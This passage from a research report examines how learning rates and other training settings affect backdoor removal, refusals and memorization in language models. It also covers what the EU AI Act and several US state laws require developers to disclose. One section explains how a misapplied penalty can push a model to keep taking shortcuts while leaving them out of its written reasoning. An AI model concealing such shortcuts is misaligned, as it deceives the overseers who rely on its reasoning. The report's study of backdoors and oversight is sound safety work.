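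Bouger and colleagues compared how removing each backdoor changed the model's activations. Removing one backdoor also suppressed another when it changed the activations in nearly the same way as removing the second directly. The second backdoor usually kept working until the similarity between the two changes passed a threshold, then failed abruptly.

They then varied the learning rate in Llama 3.1 8B while removing either the French or the positive-writing backdoor, with everything else fixed. The higher the rate, the less often the untargeted backdoors worked. Every run had the same number of steps, so a longer run at a low rate might have had the same effect. They also report no trigger-free control at the higher rates, so some of the apparent transfer could be general erosion caused by large updates.

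Removing the backdoor at the default rate barely lowered scores on standard benchmarks. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores on science questions (ARC-Easy), plausible sentence endings (HellaSwag) and exam questions (MMLU).

| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| With eight backdoors | 81.7 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| After trigger-free training | 81.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
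| After removing one backdoor | 82.1–82.7 | 59.3–59.9 | 62.1–62.7 |

The training that planted the backdoors lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU score from 74.7 to 70.0, and removing them lowered it by at most another half point. The paper shows that higher learning rates remove more backdoors, but it reports no benchmark scores for those rates, so it doesn't show how they affect general performance.

A second study from June 2026 also found that training away one backdoor can weaken another. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) added a backdoor with a known trigger to models with 7 or 8 billion weights and then trained it away. This substantially weakened a second backdoor, whose trigger the method did not use, and left the models about as useful. The main experiments all used a learning rate of 0.0001, so they provide no evidence about the effect of changing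 it. The method also assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do.

### What a high learning rate might damage

The rise-and-fall schedule worked for Li and colleagues' image classifiers partly because the fine-tuning images covered the classifier's whole task, so the network could relearn what the large steps had damaged as the rate came down. A language model's fine-tuning data covers only a small part of what the model can do. If a high rate erases refusals along with the backdoor, fine-tuning on a dataset of mathematics problems, for example, won't restore them. This could realistically happen, since Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates cause more forgetting at the same training loss. No one seems to have measured both refusals and a backdoor in one language model across several learning rates, so it is unknown whether any rate removes the backdoor and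 keeps the refusals.

A model's original learning rate schedule can hide how much removing a backdoor reduces accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied the same removal methods to backdoored image classifiers and to matched models without a working backdoor. When the original training had lowered the learning rate toward the end, three common methods reduced the matched models' accuracy by an average of 0.5 points. When the rate had stayed high, the same methods raised it by 2.1 points. Those models were undertrained, so extra fine-tuning helped them whether or not they had a working backdoor. A developer who tested only the backdoored model could see this gain and wrongly conclude that removal itself does not reduce accuracy.

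The original learning rate schedule also affected whether removal worked. The three methods removed the backdoor in all 33 runs when the learning rate had decayed, but in only 15 of 33 when it had not. Greater sharpness after decay could explain this by making the backdoor as fragile as everything else the model had learned, but the study did not test this.

In the experiments on removing backdoors from language models, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, mostly in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they knew every trigger and could test whether it still worked. A developer facing an unknown backdoor cannot run that test, and so cannot tell when the learning rate is high enough to remove it. The developer could plant a second backdoor and check whether training removes it, but its removal would not prove that the unknown one was gone too. In Bouger and colleagues' models,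 the French backdoor disappeared while the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked.

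## Whether developers should report these settings as safety information

Anyone investigating why a model stopped refusing harmful requests, or why it recites a customer's phone number, will need its training settings. These settings are public for a few open models, but for most commercial models only the developer has them, and no law clearly requires the developer to disclose them.

### What developers publish

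*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public records of training settings. It covers two open models trained with AdEMAMix, a variant of AdamW that also keeps a much longer running average of the gradient.

| | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00011 | 0.00001 |
| Final learning rate | a tenth of the peak | a tenth of the peak |
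| Batch size at the start | 4.2 million tokens | 8.4 million tokens |
| Batch size doubled after | 8 trillion tokens | 4.4 trillion tokens |
| Steps | 2.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Total text | 15 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |

The Apertus team also reports what changed or went wrong during training. They had planned to train on 9 trillion tokens, but could continue past that because the learning rate had not yet started to fall. Late in training they tried a less precise number format that ran about 26 percent faster. After roughly 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and the old format. The larger model also improved less than expected when the learning rate came down at the end. They suspect that its peak learning rate was too low, but they had no time to try more values at that scale. The team behind its successor, Apertus 1.5, doubled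 the rate.

One part of the recipe has a safety purpose. The training loss skips about 2 percent of the tokens, which makes it harder for the model to memorize passages word for word. The Apertus team tested other choices, such as the optimizer and the schedule, by comparing training loss in trial runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Switching from AdamW to AdEMAMix, for example, lowered the loss from about 2.04 to 2.00. Readers can learn in great detail how the team trained Apertus, but they can't tell whether a different learning rate would have changed its refusals.

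Even so, published settings let outsiders do calculations. With a weight decay of 0.1, the formula for cumulative weight decay implies that the earliest text's direct contribution to the 8-billion-weight model was gone by the end of training. About a third would remain in the larger model, because its learning rate was 11 times lower and it took fewer steps. A researcher looking for memorized text could use this to decide which model and which part of the data to search first.

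Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish system cards or model cards with new models. The 2025 cards for Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly cover evaluations and safeguards. They describe training in general terms and give no learning rate, batch size or weight decay.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Three of the questions are about training methods: whether a company discloses every stage of training, the objective of each stage, and the code needed to train and run the model. None of the 100 questions is about hyperparameters. DeepSeek, which publishes its learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay, scored only 32.

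In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google and OpenAI scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, while Anthropic got at least one point. A company that won't disclose its model's size is unlikely to disclose its weight decay voluntarily. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

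### A penalty on the wrong text

Some training mistakes are unrelated to the optimizer. For example, a developer might penalize a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally also apply the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

A model can avoid such a penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by still taking them but leaving them out of its written reasoning.

The KL formula for reward training indicates how strong this pressure can be. Suppose that writing about a shortcut lowers the reward by 1 unit, and that the shortcut works equally well whether or not the model writes about it. The best possible solution then multiplies the odds of a silent shortcut over an openly discussed one by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 with β = 1 and about 22,000 with β = 0.1.

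Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the model's written reasoning would think it behaved better than it did, and a list of learning rates and batch sizes would not reveal this mistake. A safety record should therefore list every reward and penalty, and the text each one applies to.

### What the law requires

The relevant rules are the EU AI Act, a voluntary EU code on how to comply with it, and three state laws on the largest American developers. None of them mentions learning rates or weight decay.

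| Rule | Does it reach hyperparameters? | Who sees the information | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Probably, in general terms | Authorities, on request | Supervision of general-purpose models |
| EU code, documentation form | Optimizer and epochs, in a sample answer | Authorities, on request | Compliance with the act |
| EU code, safety chapter | Only through a high-level description of training | EU AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Systemic risk |
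| California SB 53 | No | Public, with redactions | Catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Not in the template it shares with California | Public, with redactions | Catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if the developer's own safety framework does | Auditor, then state officials and the public, with redactions | Catastrophic risk |

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers to document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". "Parameters" here more plausibly means settings than model weights, because nobody could explain the relevance of billions of separate weights, although the annex does use the word for weights elsewhere.

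The documentation form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests that very little detail about training is enough. It recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key choices. The sample answer describes a model that starts from random weights, trains with Adam for one epoch on a large body of text, and then trains for 10 epochs on human preferences. The answer gives no learning rate, batch size, weight decay or seed. Developers may add these settings, but the form neither requires nor recommends them.

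These answers go to authorities, not to companies that build on the model. These companies can request additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers who signed the code have promised to reply within 14 days, subject to trade secret protections.

Under *Article 53*, the act also exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duty, provided that the developer publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. This exemption matters a lot for fine-tuning, because outsiders can fine-tune these models without permission and the developer does not have to tell them the training settings. A person who fine-tunes a model can become its legal provider and would then have to document the change. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only when fine-tuning takes more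 than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The Commission can amend Annex XI without a new act of parliament, so it could add a list of settings fairly easily.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code adds commitments for developers of the most capable models. They promise to give the AI Office, which supervises these models, a high-level description of how they trained a model and how this differs from their other models. They also promise to report developments that affect how well safeguards work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. A penalty misapplied to the written reasoning could cause this, though developers would have to report it only if they put that model on the market. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google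 and OpenAI as signatories.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions and structure of the frontier AI laws in California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the usual duties under these laws as transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. In California, the report on a new model includes details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

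Most of the behaviors that training settings affect cause far less harm than these laws address. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Leaking a phone number or flattering a user doesn't meet that definition, but a model that stops refusing harmful requests might if it could help someone make a weapon.

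Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement. According to the law firm Akerman, the auditors determine whether a developer follows its stated protocols. An auditor can therefore check whether a developer keeps training records and tests refusals at several learning rates if its framework promises to do so, but the audit may not cover these practices if the framework never mentions them. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

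### What a record would be good for

Recording the settings takes almost no effort, because a training run can't start without them. Keeping the record accurate takes more discipline, because people restart jobs by hand, change a value for a few hundred steps and forget to write it down. The European Commission's safety chapter similarly notes that by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten, so the developer has to start keeping it beforehand.

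Suppose an updated support chatbot begins to recite phone numbers. An investigator with records of both versions can compare their training settings. If the old version comes from the first epoch and the new one from the second, the extra epoch is a plausible cause, since leakage differed about twofold between two such versions in one of the TRAP experiments. If the settings are identical, the investigator should look at the data first.

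The record only shows which settings might have caused a change in behavior. If five settings changed between versions, reversing each one separately takes five new training runs, and testing every combination takes 32. This may be affordable for a fine-tuned model, but it almost never is for a pretrained one.

Unreported settings also hinder research. To estimate how much early training data Llama 3 405B had forgotten, Bordt and colleagues had to assume a weight decay of 0.1. If the true value were a third of that, the model would forget early text three times as slowly, and their estimate would be badly wrong. Ning and colleagues found that modest changes in settings could reverse which model performed better, and they ask researchers to report how results vary across settings. A list of settings won't allow exact replication, though, since Chang and colleagues got different weak points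 even when they repeated a run with the same seed.

People who fine-tune a model probably have the most to gain from this reporting. They need to know which optimizer the developer used, because switching between AdamW and Muon can cause extra forgetting. They also need to know how far the learning rate had fallen by the end of pretraining. Hernández-Cano and colleagues stopped at a tenth of the peak rate partly to make later fine-tuning more stable. Marin's team could trace poor fine-tuning results to a possible cause because it knew its own pretraining schedule.

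A plain warning would be even more useful. A developer could fine-tune its own model on harmless data at several learning rates, measure refusals each time, and tell users the rate above which refusals began to disappear. Most users could not work out this rate from the raw pretraining settings.

### Trade secrets

Developers have commercial reasons to disclose little about how they train their models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training compute and training method.

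A single model's settings are probably not worth much to a rival. The best learning rate depends on the model's size, data, batch size and optimizer, so a rival can't simply copy it. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute publish theirs. Settings for a series of models are more valuable, because a competitor who had the learning rates for five sizes of a model could fit a curve and predict the right rate for a sixth. The Apertus team wanted this kind of rule but had no time to work one out. Developers therefore have some commercial reason to withhold complete records for a whole family of models.

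The trade-secret objection is much weaker against confidential disclosure. The AI Office already has to protect the trade secrets it receives. An auditor in Illinois could read a complete record and publish only a conclusion, for example that the developer tested refusals at three learning rates and released the version with the lowest harmful-response rate. This would let the auditor check the developer's claims without revealing the settings to competitors.

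Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure, which can't by itself create the trust that public disclosure can. An auditor who learns in confidence that a model loses its refusals easily also can't tell the thousands of people fine-tuning it.

Developers should publish a short record of these settings if outsiders can train the model further, either because the weights are released or because the developer sells a fine-tuning service. A developer that has released the weights has little left to protect by hiding the learning rate. If outsiders can only query the model, a confidential record is enough for most purposes. Fine-tuning services should also tell customers the actual learning rate. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, GPT-4o's misalignment shrank by three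 quarters at 3 percent of the default rate, and a customer who knows only that a run used "the default" can't compare it with other published results.

### Interacting settings and small effects

A single setting can be close to meaningless on its own. Weight decay, for example, usually acts through its product with the learning rate, so knowing only that one run had three times the weight decay of another doesn't tell a reader which run forgets faster. This is a good argument against reporting a few isolated numbers, but reporting the settings together avoids the problem, because a reader who has both values can multiply them.

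Reporting every setting could also obscure the important ones, because the configuration of a large run can fill hundreds of lines, most of them irrelevant to safety. Partnership on AI's *Suggested Documentation Sections for Models* warns that companies could hide key information by publishing a lot of less important detail. Developers would probably do best to publish a one-page record for readers and store the complete configuration for investigators.

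Critics can also fairly object that many of the effects are small or inconsistent. Smaller batches reduced recitation in one experiment and increased memorization in another, and changing only the random seed can shift refusal rates by a few points. A regulator would be wrong to cap the learning rate or certify a weight decay value as safe on this evidence. Such rules might lead developers to choose settings that look good to the regulator.

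However, developers can record what they did without making any such claim, and better records would make it easier to find out why the experiments disagree. The weak evidence does limit how much effort is reasonable. Taking an hour to save a configuration file is easy to justify, but developers would do better to run tests than to spend weeks writing an explanation for each value.

### Why not just test the model?

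Users deal with the finished model, so if it refuses harmful requests and nobody will train it further, they have little reason to care about its learning rate. A good refusal test is far better evidence about refusals than any list of settings, and a developer with time for only one should run the test.

But a test covers only the behavior it measures. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and Lu and colleagues' models had nearly the same refusal rates until further training made the rates diverge. The settings would not have predicted either result. They are useful when someone has noticed a problem and wants to find its cause, or is about to train the model again.

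Test results can also be hard to interpret if the developer doesn't report how it chose which saved version to release. Suppose a developer tests 20 saved versions on 1,000 harmful requests each, and the true rate at which every version answers such requests is 5 percent. The standard error of each result is 0.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking version will typically score about 3.7 percent. Reporting that score without mentioning the other 19 versions makes the model look safer than it is. Retesting the chosen version on new requests solves the problem, but an outsider needs to know whether the developer did so.

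### A sample record

The record below is for an invented company that fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter chat model on 24,000 customer-service conversations. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that each field matters for safety in a fine-tuning run like this.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW, all weights trained; the base model also used AdamW | Moderate |
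| **Peak learning rate** | 0.00001, after 30 warmup steps | **Strong** |
| Final learning rate | 0.000001, cosine schedule | Weak |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | Weak |
| Batch size | 64 conversations | Mixed |
| **Amount of training** | Three epochs (1,125 steps) planned; released version had two (750 steps) | **Strong** |
| Seeds | 11, 12 and 13; released version is 12, whose harmful-response rate was the middle one | Strong for the number of runs, none for the seed values |
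| Rewards and penalties | None; the loss covers only the company's replies, not the customers' messages | Moderate |
| Mid-run changes | Seed 12 restarted at step 400 after a hardware failure; gradient clipping was off by mistake until step 425 | Untested |
| **Rule for choosing the version** | Lowest held-out loss among versions saved every 125 steps, if it answers under 5 percent of 1,000 harmful requests; confirmed on 1,000 new requests | **Strong** |
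| Settings swept with safety tests | Learning rate only, three seeds each: harmful-response rates of 3.1 percent at 0.000005, 3.4 percent at 0.00001 and 7.9 percent at 0.00002, all after two epochs | Strong for the learning rate, little for other settings |

The case for reporting the peak learning rate has the broadest support. The rate affected memorization and the loss of general ability even at equal training loss, and studies of refusals mostly agree that higher rates do more damage. There is also strong evidence that the amount of training affects memorization and emergent misalignment, though studies disagree about its effect on refusals. The rule for choosing which version to release belongs with the amount of training, because it determines how much training the released model had.

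Weight decay gets a low rating here because a short fine-tuning run is too brief for it to have much effect. In a pretraining record, weight decay and the final learning rate would both deserve a moderate rating because they can change how a model responds to later fine-tuning.

The entry about the gradient-clipping mistake is worth keeping, even though the mistake may have had no effect and the company could leave the entry out without anyone noticing. Nobody has tested how 25 steps without clipping affect refusals. If seed 12 later behaves differently from the other two seeds, an investigator would want to know about those steps before attributing the difference to chance.

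The learning-rate sweep was the most expensive entry to produce, since it took nine training runs. It leaves open whether the rise to 7.9 percent came from closer fitting to the training data, because the company compared the three rates after equal numbers of epochs. Adding each run's training loss to the record would cost nothing and would show whether the versions had learned the data equally well.
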